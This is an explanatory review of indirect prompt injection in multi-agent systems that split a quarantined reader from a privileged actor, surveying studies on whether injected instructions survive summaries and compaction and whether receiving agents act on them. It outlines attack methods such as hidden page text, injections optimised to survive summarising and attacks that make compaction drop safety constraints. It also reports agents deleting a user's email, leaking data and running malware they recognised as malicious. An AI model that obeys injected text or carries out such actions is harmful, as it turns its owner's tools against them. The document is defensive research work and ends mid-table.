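# Injected instructions and summaries in quarantined multi-agent systems

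## What does it mean for an instruction to survive a summary?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider puts instructions into content that an AI system will later read, such as a web page, an email or a CV, hoping the system will follow them. One defence splits the system into two agents. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted content and has no powerful tools or private data. A privileged agent can send, buy, delete or publish, and is not supposed to see that content. The quarantined agent still has to pass something to the privileged one, often a summary. If the injected instruction survives in that summary, whether quoted or reworded, the privileged agent is still exposed to it.

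### Models, tools and context

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, called its context, and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model itself only produces text, so to turn it into an agent, developers describe tools in the context, such as one for searching a mailbox or making a payment, and fix a format for requesting them. Ordinary code around the model detects requests in that format, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with the role that produced it: system, user, assistant or tool. Before each run of the model, the code flattens the whole list into a single string.

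That string mixes text from people the agent should obey with text that could come from anyone. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, classes the developer's and user's prompts as trusted and tool results as untrusted, and notes that they all share one context. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p||d), where the model F receives the prompt p with outside data d appended. Nothing stops an adversary from putting an instruction in d. The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and "indirect prompt injection" appeared a few months later in the subtitle of *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). The attack is indirect because the attacker can plant the instruction in something the system will read, without access to the system itself.

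SQL injection looks similar. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the user's input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because inside a model there is no "data" or "instruction", only the next token. Developers mark outside text with delimiters and role labels, and train models to give those marks some weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers these marks useful engineering, but not a hard security boundary. As of October 2026, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) still describes current models as lacking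 such a boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much role labels affect a model's internal activity. It wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained classifiers to tell from that activity which label a passage had. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When the model was then given text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text. Sounding like a user had the same internal effect as the user label, and it outweighed the real label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attacked runs in which the system does what the outsider wanted) rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

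Models do seem to keep some record of where text came from. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) could still read a passage's role off the model's internal state after changing the passage's content and format. Finding that record did not by itself tell them what to edit in order to change the agent's next action. A model without a built-in separation between instructions and data can therefore have quite good information about its sources, but nothing forces it to act on that information. One attempt to build the separation in, *ASIDE* (2025), rotates the numerical vectors that stand for words in the data, so that a word enters the model differently as data and as instruction. An ordinary model uses the same vector for both. Models with this change separate the two better, but the separation is still a matter of degree, unlike in a parameterised query.

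Security engineers have an older name for the failure that follows, the confused deputy. This is a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. In the textbook case, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. An email assistant that deletes its owner's mail because of an instruction in an incoming message is also a confused deputy, since the sender has no power to delete the mail and the assistant does. David C thinks engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what a confused model can do. The post passes on the rule that a model that processes information from some party should have no more privileges than that party has.

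### The dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) had already described a similar design. The design assumes that nobody will fix the problem inside the model. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools. A quarantined model handles any text an outsider might have touched, has no tools, and might start following injected instructions at any moment. A controller, which is regular software with no language model in it, runs both models, carries out the actions and holds the untrusted text in named variables.

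Willison's example is a user who asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest email and store it under the name VAR1.
3. The controller does so. The privileged model sees the name and never the email.
4. The privileged model asks for the quarantined model to summarise VAR1.
5. The controller puts the real email in place of the name, runs the quarantined model on it and stores the result as VAR2. It tells the privileged model only that the summary is finished.
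6. The privileged model asks the controller to show the user a short introduction followed by VAR2, and the controller fills in the text on the screen.

An injected instruction in the email may take over the quarantined model and make it write anything in VAR2. But no model with tools reads VAR2, so the instruction can't use the assistant's tools. The user does read VAR2, and Willison concedes that the summary could still be written to persuade the user to do something foolish.

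The quarantine depends on a rule that Willison calls "absolutely crucial": unfiltered output from the quarantined model must never reach the privileged one. The one exception is when the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the output is one of those categories before passing it on. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) restate the rule in programming terms, saying that the privileged model can manipulate a variable but cannot dereference it (look up what it contains).

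A pipeline that gives its privileged agent a readable summary breaks this rule, however strictly it otherwise separates the two agents, because a model with tools then reads text from a model that an outsider may control. Willison warned in the same post against chaining models together, because the output of one could contain the original injection or a modified version of it. Two years later, in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) went further, writing that any exposure to potentially malicious tokens taints the entire output and that a designer should assume the attacker controls all of it. Under the rule about privileges, an agent that acts on a summary of a stranger's email is processing information from the stranger, so it should have only a stranger's privileges, which are too limited for tasks such as sending money.

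People build such pipelines mostly because the pure pattern cannot do a lot of the work they want done. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data contains. Fetching an email and displaying its summary qualifies. Completing everything due today in a to-do app does not, because the planner needs the contents of the items to pick the tools, and it sees only variable names. Willison calls the solution "pretty bad" because it is complex and makes the experience worse for users, and he notes that one mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model wastes all the effort. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two later designs, CaMeL and FIDES, as implementations of the pattern. Both keep the variables and add labels that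 track where data came from. The simpler compromise is to let the summary through and hope that summarising strips the instruction out.

### Presence, obedience and action

Whether that hope is reasonable is an empirical question. Willison's rule is to treat every summary as hostile, but it doesn't establish how many of them are. Finding out requires checking separately whether the instruction is in the hand-off, whether the privileged agent obeys it, and whether the harmful action then takes place.

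Many tests report only whether the attack succeeded in the end. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) gives a simple example of what this leaves out. One agent fetches a poisoned web page and writes a summary into shared memory, a second agent reads the memory, and the attack fails. The summary may have dropped the instruction, or the instruction may have come through intact and the second agent refused it. Both would give a success rate of zero, but they call for different precautions. If only the second agent's refusal stopped the attack, replacing it with a cheaper model that is more likely to follow injected instructions would make the system vulnerable. Wang's remedy is to plant a unique marker string inside each injected instruction and log how far the marker travels. This is a clear improvement on a single score, but it would miss a summary that restated the instruction in different words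 and left out the marker.

How often planted text survives a summary can differ greatly from how often an agent acts on it. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) tested this in coding agents, which regularly summarise their own long conversations to free up space. Text planted in the conversation got into the summary every time, at every length tested. The harmful action followed in nearly all of the short test conversations, but in only about 20–40% of those at the size real agents compress. Both measurements are needed, because the summaries alone would suggest a total failure, and the actions alone would not show that summarising never removed the planted text.

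Obeying an injected instruction and carrying out the action it asks for are also different, as the widely used benchmark AgentDojo illustrates. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. These contain 97 ordinary user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing each task with each goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. The benchmark reports how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved. Fixed code determines these results by inspecting the state of the environment afterwards, for example whether an email was sent or money was moved, because a language model acting as judge might be misled by the same injection.

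In one travel case, the attacker wanted the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. The attack success rate against GPT-4o, then a leading model, was 0%, but the agent often did one of the two things, and the score didn't reflect this partial compliance. In a simple defence from the same paper, the agent chooses which tools it will need before it reads anything untrusted. This lowered the success rate to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only involve reading, while the attacker needs to send something. The defence improves safety, but the result doesn't show that the model became better at ignoring injected instructions, since it often lacked the tool to carry them out.

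AgentDojo is still used. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes it as having over 900 combinations of task and attack, and *StepGuard* (2026) runs it alongside AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer and less predictable tasks. It has two limits as a test of hand-offs. First, as Wang notes, it doesn't break results down by stage, so its scores can't show whether an attack failed because the summary left out the injected instruction or because the agent reading the summary ignored it. Second, Wang and colleagues object that benchmarks of this kind mostly set tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full, which makes defences that discard outside information look better than they are.

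### When only the influence gets through

Suppose one agent summarises the reviews of several toasters, and a second agent orders whichever comes out best. A seller has planted one of the reviews. If the summary that reaches the second agent contains a directive to buy the seller's toaster, this is instruction survival. If the summary contains no directive but rates the seller's mediocre toaster as excellent, the second agent orders the wrong toaster even though it does its job correctly. This is influence survival, in which the outsider has changed a fact, a choice or a value in the hand-off without leaving an instruction there.

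The Guardian tested ChatGPT's search tool with hidden text, an incident that OECD's *ChatGPT Search Vulnerable to Manipulation via Hidden Text* (2024) lists under December 2024. The newspaper set up a fake page of product reviews, for a camera according to heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, and hid text on it. In the passage that Search Engine Journal quotes, hidden instructions to be favourable produced an entirely positive summary even when the page also had negative reviews. Hidden fake reviews with no instructions in them could also produce a positive assessment. The summarising model can therefore reach the same positive summary by following hidden instructions or by relying on fake reviews, and a filter that searched the finished summary for commands could easily find nothing in either case.

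Injected text can distort numbers as much as prose. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested models as reviewers of scientific papers and found that injected text raised the scores of weak papers and softened the criticism of them for several models, though the GPT-5 family was much less affected. A score out of ten can therefore be wrong because of an injected instruction even though the score can't contain the instruction itself. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a related attack in which the agent mistakes untrusted data for trusted data, without needing a command.

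Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a reason not to treat all surviving influence as a security failure. In their version of a product recommender, an isolated model reduces each review to a few fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and a separate step adds up the results. An injected review can claim every category, but so can a review that is merely full of praise, and neither can change how the system categorizes the other reviews. The injection gains the seller nothing that ordinary lying wouldn't. This argument seems right for that design, but it is much less reassuring when one model reads all the reviews together, since the Guardian's hidden text could override the other reviews on the page.

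The stakes also depend on which value the outsider can change. The same paper describes a quarantined model that finds an email address in untrusted text and stores it in a variable, to which the privileged model then sends a message. The privileged model never sees the address, so no instruction can reach it by that path, but if the quarantined model picked out the attacker's address, the message goes to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that agents that communicate only through symbols remain vulnerable to injections that aim only to alter a result, such as which hotel to recommend. Willison's variables can therefore prevent instruction survival entirely while barely reducing influence survival.

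### From free prose to a single yes or no

Hand-offs range from a readable summary to a bare variable, and they differ mainly in how much of the outsider's wording they can carry.

| Hand-off | What the privileged agent reads | Room for an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | A summary in the quarantined agent's own words | Ample |
| Extraction | Passages copied out of the source | Ample, possibly in the outsider's exact words |
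| Stored note | A summary saved to memory, perhaps for a later session | Ample, and the effect may come much later |
| Set of fields | A form with named entries | Depends on how many entries accept free text |
| Short string | A name or title with a length limit | Little, though perhaps enough |
| Number or date | A price, a score, years of experience | None in words |
| Item from a fixed list | One category out of several | None |
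| Yes or no | Whether a file contains an invoice | None |

Developers can enforce the lower rows with constrained decoding, which forces a model's output into a set format, or with a simple check by the controller. The middle rows are more doubtful. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest letting through only a strict description of outside software, with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison wonders whether even 30 characters might be enough for a creative attacker.

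At the bottom of the table, nothing resembling an instruction can get through, but a malicious file can still influence what the system does. In the invoice example, also from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an isolated model reads each file and answers only whether it contains an invoice, and a second model emails the matching files to the accounts department. An attacker can write a file that the first model wrongly marks as an invoice, so that it is sent with the rest, but the attacker could also get a file sent by putting a real invoice in the folder.

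## Do ordinary summaries remove injected instructions?

A free-prose summary can carry an injected instruction, but the model writing it may leave the instruction out. In the tests so far, some models leave it out nearly every time and others almost never do. The task also matters, because a model told to record every rule it finds is likely to record the injected one too.

### A marker in a two-agent relay

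The closest look at the hand-off itself is *Kill-Chain Canaries*, which Wang published in spring 2026. The test system consists of a shared memory and a few simulated tools, including one that fetches web pages and one that emails reports. The marker in each injected instruction is a random code, and Wang records the furthest of four stages that it reached:

1. Exposure: a tool returns text with the code in it.
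2. Storage: an agent writes the code into shared memory.
3. Relay: a second agent reads it from there.
4. Execution: the code appears in something an agent sends out through a tool.

The latest version covers 950 runs with five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek Chat v3, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of those runs, 764 use plain text, including 256 with no attack. In some text runs, the agent finds a poisoned record already in memory or receives the injected instruction in a tool result next to a genuine document. In others, the instruction tells the agent to raise its own permissions first. Only the relay has a hand-off between two agents, where the second agent reads the summary and then sends out a report.

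Every model saw every injected instruction in the text runs. In the relay, with no defence switched on, the results then split sharply:

| Model | Runs | Code reached storage | Code reached execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

All 19 codes that reached storage got past the second agent to execution, so whether each attack worked depended on the summary. Wang concludes that Claude's defence acts during summarising. The relay results alone can't establish that, because both Claude models also scored zero in the text runs that had no second agent. The models may be good at ignoring blunt injected instructions in any context.

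Wang later repeated the relay with instructions in PDF files and mixed the models, with three runs for each pair:

| Writer of the summary | Reader of the summary | Code reached storage | Code reached execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat v3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

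Claude Haiku kept the code out of memory when it wrote the summary itself, but acted on the instruction in two of three runs when another model had written the summary. Wang suggests that Haiku filters only the text it writes itself, but offers this only as a hypothesis because the confidence interval for the two-in-three rate is 21% to 94%.

The text runs don't fit that hypothesis well. Haiku encountered poisoned records that were in memory from the start in 20 runs and never acted on one. DeepSeek didn't act on such records in any of its 24 runs either, but the attack succeeded in all eight runs where the instruction came through a summary. Perhaps a summary makes suspicious text from an outside source read like an ordinary working note, so the next model is more likely to follow it. If so, a summariser that keeps the instruction could be worse than no summariser. Nobody has tested this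 directly in Wang's setting, and three runs with one pair of models can't settle it.

The wording of the summary seems to matter too. When GPT-4o-mini both summarized a PDF and read the summary, the code reached the reader every time, but the reader acted on it in none of the runs with visible text and a third of those with hidden text. When DeepSeek wrote the summary, GPT-4o-mini acted on the code in all three runs. Wang guesses that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini weakened it by paraphrasing.

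### How much the zeros support

Wang concludes from these results that systems should send everything that enters shared memory through a model that has passed a test of this kind. Such a test is a sensible way to choose between two summarisers, but the zeros are too little evidence for a guarantee.

The paper's 95% confidence interval for 0 out of 40 extends to 8%. Even that upper limit may be too low, because Wang ran the models at temperature zero, the setting that makes their output most repeatable, and twenty runs of much the same attack provide less information than twenty different attacks. Every run used the same type of task, summarising a document and emailing the result. The injected instructions were explicit and undisguised, and Wang acknowledges that real attackers use disguise and social engineering. Newer models have replaced all five (GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024), so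 the ranking has little practical use now. Wang also could not tell whether the zeros came from Claude's training, the system prompt or the design of the tools.

The random code is a bigger problem than the sample size. A good summary tends to leave out meaningless characters, even when it keeps the request in other words. The log would then miss the attack at both the storage and execution stages, because Wang counts an attack as successful only when the code appears in what the agent sends. An agent could email a private report to the attacker without the code and still be scored as safe. Wang describes the Claude summaries as accurate and free of adversarial content, which may well be true, but the figures measure only whether the code appears.

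Wang's accounts of one defence also conflict. The write filter scans text for suspicious keywords before an agent saves it to memory. In the text results, Wang reports that four defence conditions, including this filter, left the attack success rate at 100% for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek in the relay. Wang says the filter failed because the poisoned text was already in memory before the filter could run. That explains a failure on preloaded records, but not in the relay, where the agent writes the summary itself and the filter should inspect it.

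In the PDF results, the filter stopped the attack in all 12 runs, and Wang describes this as extending the earlier finding to "all evaluated injection surfaces". The two accounts of the text relay can't both be right. According to the abstract of Wang's updated version, all four defences fail on at least one surface, which fits either account because the filter would fail on preloaded records anyway. It is therefore unclear from the paper whether a keyword scan of the hand-off would have caught these instructions.

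Some of the counts also disagree. The headline figure for Claude is 0 out of 164 runs, but the breakdown by scenario adds up to 160. Wang reports checking all 22 successful text attacks by hand, to make sure that no model had merely quoted the code while refusing, but the same breakdown lists 49. None of this changes the relay figures, but it suggests reading the paper as a pilot study with a good method.

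### Tests that track the meaning

Later experiments have looked for the instruction's content instead of a code. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested 29 hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in October 2026. An agent looks up compliance rules in a company's document store and saves any it finds to its memory. An outside attacker has planted a false rule there that requires copies of outgoing email to be sent to the attacker. In a later session, with the old conversation gone, a user asks for an ordinary status email. Leong counts the rule as stored if the saved note names the attacker's address, whatever the note's wording.

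Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not store the rule, even though the user had told the agent to save rules. This agrees with Wang's result, but uses newer models and a better measure. Many of the other models did store the rule, and 18 of the 29 then sent the sensitive document to the attacker in at least some runs.

Claude Haiku 4.5 stored nothing in Wang's relay, but Leong places it among the models that can hold the rule without acting on it. It sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs where the user asked only for a draft. In a follow-up where the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, the attacker received a copy in 6 of 20 runs. Wang's and Leong's results most likely differ because of the task, since the agent's job in Leong's test was to save rules and the planted document looked like one.

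In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) report much higher survival. They wrote 310 cases and ran them on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. A second model judged whether the malicious meaning was still in memory afterwards, and its verdicts matched those of two human annotators about 91% of the time. The meaning persisted in 84.2% of cases. In 50.3%, the whole attack succeeded, from storage to a harmful result in a later session.

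One of their examples shows how a summary can make planted text more dangerous. A PDF for new suppliers contains a payment procedure that is valid only until June 30. The agent saves the payment details as a supplier preference but omits the date. On July 13 it pays an invoice into an obsolete account because its note describes the procedure as a standing rule. Nothing in the note is false, and a marker string would not help diagnose the error, since the harm came from omitting the date.

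Chen and colleagues, however, designed their cases to give the agent a reason to save something, and some of the malicious content arrives as a direct instruction rather than in a document. Their 84.2% is therefore not a rate for ordinary summaries. They also tested no Anthropic model. Wang's zeros come from the opposite end of the range, a task that gives a summariser no reason to keep the outsider's text.

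*Bad Memory* offers some support for the idea that writing is the safer step. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted malicious text in the files that two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, load as standing guidance, and the text could steer both the current session and later ones. Getting the agents to write such text into those files from outside content was much harder. But that finding comes from exploratory attempts reported in a footnote without counts, and an agent has more reason to guard its own instruction files than a summary of a web page.

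### Why a summariser keeps or drops a directive

A summariser can drop an injected instruction just because it is irrelevant, without recognising it as an attack. Someone who asks for a summary of a page about hiking boots wants to know about the boots, so the summariser could leave out a request to email a stranger.

The same habit does damage when the directive comes from the user, as happens during compaction, when an agent summarises its own long conversation. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group than *Kill-Chain Canaries*, studies what happens to side constraints, which are instructions about how to do a task rather than what the task is, such as a request to see every draft before it goes out.

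Their opening experiment is based on an incident in which an agent deleted a user's email. A user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when a message told it only to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had silently dropped the constraint in 28 of those 30. Summaries kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions, which means many agents that had lost it still deleted nothing. Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

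The full test put 15 such constraints into long conversations involving chat, work with tools, or research. A model judged whether the meaning of each constraint survived compaction. On average, the compactors kept 17% of the constraints. Results for one commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. In a separate set of coding sessions, where the constraints came from real bug reports rather than from the researchers, no compactor kept more than 28.6%.

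Wang and colleagues also found that retention of constraints was about 90% in tool-use conversations of 10,000 tokens and fell as the conversations grew to 100,000. Most compactors kept constraints better when they came late in the conversation, close to the request for a summary. Marking constraints as important raised one compactor's retention from 9% to 22%. Of the five types of constraint, compactors preserved rules about how to work worst and tended to preserve users' preferences best.

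*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar bias in real coding sessions, where compaction drops instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed when the researchers forced models with very long contexts to compact early, so a developer who looked only at task scores would miss the lost instructions. An agent can recover its goal and progress by re-reading its files, but a rule the user typed exists only in the conversation.

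The 17% figure doesn't mean that summaries also remove 83% of injected instructions. It comes mostly from contexts of around 100,000 tokens, and the same compactors kept far more in short contexts. A quarantined agent often reads only a single page or email. An injected instruction can also look like part of the task or like something the user said, so a compactor can keep it while losing what the user really said. *Compaction Laundering* reports that in five coding agents, planted text passed into the summary as the user's own instruction 87–100% of the time.

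The comparison group in that experiment was four coding agents that keep each message's role separate from its text. In these agents, planted text passed as the user's instruction 0% of the time, but it often still appeared in the summary as something a document had contained. Reporting the text this way is a third outcome, besides keeping it as an instruction or dropping it. It may be the most useful one for a privileged agent, since a note that a page contained a suspicious instruction is accurate and worth having. However, it still puts the outsider's words in front of an agent with tools.

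Models may also drop directives from summaries because developers train them to disregard instructions in tool results. Leong's results suggest this. The agent had orders to save rules, so irrelevance can't explain why Opus and Sonnet mostly didn't save this one. Models from different companies also behaved differently under identical conditions, which suggests that the cause lies in how each company builds its models. This is an inference from behaviour, because nobody has isolated the cause by training otherwise identical models with and without examples of disregarding such instructions.

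The demand for completeness works against both. Developers want summaries to keep details such as the order number or the deadline, so they tell the model to preserve them. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, point out that a model told to summarise faithfully is also being told to recall the attacker's details accurately. Products can build the same expectation into a template, as Amazon's Bedrock does for its session summaries. Telling the summariser to ignore injected instructions helps only a little. In the *Compaction Laundering* experiments, adding a real vendor's rule of this kind to an exposed coding agent stopped 13–25% of the planted text. The model could obey the rule and still record the text, because it mistook the text for something the user had said.

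Wang and colleagues found that extracting constraints separately preserved them better than improving the prompt did. A small model reads only the user's messages and copies any constraint into a list, which the software attaches to the summary. Retention rose above 90% in all three kinds of conversation. The method works because the software can identify the user's messages without relying on the summariser. It preserves the user's constraints but doesn't remove an outsider's text from the summary.

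### When the outsider aims at the summariser

In most of these tests, the injected instruction targets whichever agent reads it. An outsider who knows the text will be summarized can write it so that the instruction survives the summary, but there is little evidence on how well this works.

Mahoney, Erichson and Wei, a Berkeley-linked team, studied this question in two undated project notes. In the earlier note, they observe that summarising agents often dilute or neutralise injected instructions, which gives multi-agent systems some natural robustness. The team then used automatic optimisation to produce injections designed to persist. In initial experiments, these injections survived summarisation and influenced later agents.

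In the follow-up, Mahoney and colleagues report results much less favourable to the attacker. The optimised injections succeeded in very shallow systems but did poorly in those with two or more layers, where intermediate agents often diluted or removed them. The team calls the systems surprisingly robust and concludes that small improvements to existing attack methods won't be enough against larger ones.

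Neither note gives success rates, names the models or defines a layer. A pipeline with one reader and one actor is probably near the shallow end, where the attack worked, so the reassuring part of the result may not apply to it. Adding more summarisers might help, though the team notes that this adds computation and delay. Each extra summary could also drop the user's own constraints, and *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that agents lose more rules as compactions accumulate.

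*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks on agents, found a compatible result when it passed text through simulated summarising, paraphrasing and compression. Injections optimised for summarisation kept their intent more often than ordinary ones, but their exact wording was still easily lost, which is another reason to distrust marker strings. The study withholds its examples and reports trends without rates, so it shows that an outsider can make an injection more likely to survive, but not how much more likely.

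In Twin Agent, a design that separates reading from acting, an attacker could make the reading agent forward text. Attackers can also target what a summary leaves out. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that biases compaction so that the summary loses a legitimate safety constraint. This attack can work even if no injected instruction survives in the summary. In the email experiment, an agent that had lost only the words "don't act until I tell you to" deleted messages on its own.

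### Instructions stand out, but data may not

Recent models have become fairly good at spotting injected instructions as they summarise. Fei and colleagues found that frontier models usually mark these instructions as injected when compacting a conversation. The same models rarely marked injected data, which the team explains with experiments and proofs.

Their experiments use Progent, a program that reads the user's request, determines which tool calls the request justifies and blocks the rest. After compaction, Progent may read a summary instead of the request. In all 1,108 automatic compactions the team recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted the summary as if it were a message from the user.

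In one test, the user has already stated whom to pay when an attacker's notice gives a different account number as a fact, with no instruction. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. A policy written from a frontier model's summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases. When a different model wrote the policy, the figure was 59%. A policy written from the user's own words allowed it in 0% of cases.

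If the summary drops the attacker's account number, a later model that hasn't been shown the number elsewhere almost certainly can't name it. Fei and colleagues prove this with a short counting argument. Suppose the policy is at most ℓ characters long, and the account number is unpredictable enough that any single guess is right with probability at most 2^(−h). A text of ℓ characters contains at most ℓ² different substrings, so the chance that one of them is the account number is at most ℓ² × 2^(−h). For a policy of 1,000 characters and an account number with 60 bits of unpredictability (h = 60), that is less than one in a trillion.

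A policy can still allow a payment to the attacker's account if it doesn't restrict the recipient. With a compaction prompt that suppresses identifiers, the policies still permitted the attacker's transfer in 41% of the banking episodes. Removing the attacker's details from a hand-off therefore helps only if the privileged agent, or whatever checks its actions, doesn't treat a missing detail as permission to use any value.

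A second proof concerns the details that remain. Take a system that sees only text, with nothing else to tell it who wrote which part. Let P_L be the probability distribution of everything it reads when a legitimate source wrote a particular record, and P_A the distribution when the attacker wrote it. Let p_L and p_A be the chances that the system then permits a sensitive action using the value in that record, such as a payment to the account it names. Fei and colleagues prove that

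p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

The bound follows because the system permits the action with a probability that depends only on the text. Averaging that probability over P_L gives p_L, and averaging it over P_A gives p_A. By definition, the two averages of a function with values between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the distributions. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker's records match genuine ones perfectly, and nothing else in the text distinguishes them, the system accepts both equally often. The bound still applies with a better summariser or a stricter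 prompt, because each works on the same text.

An injected instruction is usually easy to spot in a rent notice because it addresses the model, which real notices don't do. The distributions of injected and real notices are then far apart, and a good summariser can use that difference. A fraudulent notice that gives a new account number is harder to distinguish from a real one, since landlords do change banks.

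The theorem describes the worst case, and many real forgeries will be clumsy enough to detect. It also stops applying once the system has evidence from outside the text about who wrote it. Fei and colleagues use such evidence in their defence. The agent can read the summary, but the program that sets its permissions receives only exact copies of the user's authenticated messages. When they re-ran 40 attacked episodes with this defence, no attacker action went through, although the agent still read the summary. However, the defence requires the user to have stated the important value. If the user asks the agent to pay whichever account the landlord's latest notice gives, the user's messages contain no account number to check the payment against. The system can then reject a well-made forgery more often than a genuine notice only by authenticating the notice's source.

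## Does the privileged agent act on what another agent passes it?

An injected instruction that survives the summary takes effect only if the next agent obeys it. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes obeyed when another model had written the summary. Larger tests also found that models followed instructions from another agent that they refused when the instructions appeared in a document. The newest models resist injected instructions much better than the models in those tests, but their published figures mostly cover web pages, files and tools rather than messages from a partner agent.

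### Requests from a peer and from a document

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models control of a computer terminal and tried to make each one install malware. The request came from the user, from a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document.

| Source of the request | Models that ran the malware |
|---|---|
| The user's prompt | 17 of 18 |
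| A retrieved document | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 all refused a request when it was in a document but complied when the same request came from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

The comparison is cruder than the table suggests because a model counted as vulnerable if the attack worked even once in up to 18 attempts. A model that failed once therefore scores the same as one that failed every time. For the 15 models that failed in both settings, the study doesn't show whether the attack worked more often when it came from the peer than when it came from the document.

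The peer also passed on only the command, whereas in the user's prompt and in the document the command came with text meant to persuade the model to run it. The three models that refused had recognised the request as malicious, perhaps partly because of the persuasive text. If so, the attack worked through a peer partly because the peer had removed that text, as a summary might. Testing the bare command in a document would separate the effect of removing the text from the effect of trust in peers.

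A follow-up with GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the terminal with a tool meant only for a simple network check. The attack still worked through the user's prompt and the document, but failed in all three models when it came from a peer agent. The receiving agent took only the network address it needed from the message. With a more flexible tool, the attack through a peer worked again. Lupinacci and colleagues describe the models as behaving as if "capability implies permission". In the test with the user's prompt, five models recognised the malware as malicious but still ran it.

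### Fourteen attacks on a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how often such attacks work in a larger system, where six agents analyse financial documents. One agent retrieves company filings, others run calculations, analyse results, check compliance and write the output, and an orchestrator assigns the work and collects the results. Paul and Nandy tried 14 types of attack, with 50 injected texts for each, and counted an attack as successful when an agent did something outside its permitted role.

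| Route of the attack | Types | Success with warnings in the prompts only | Success with four added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |
| Overall | 14 | 31.2% | 4.2% |

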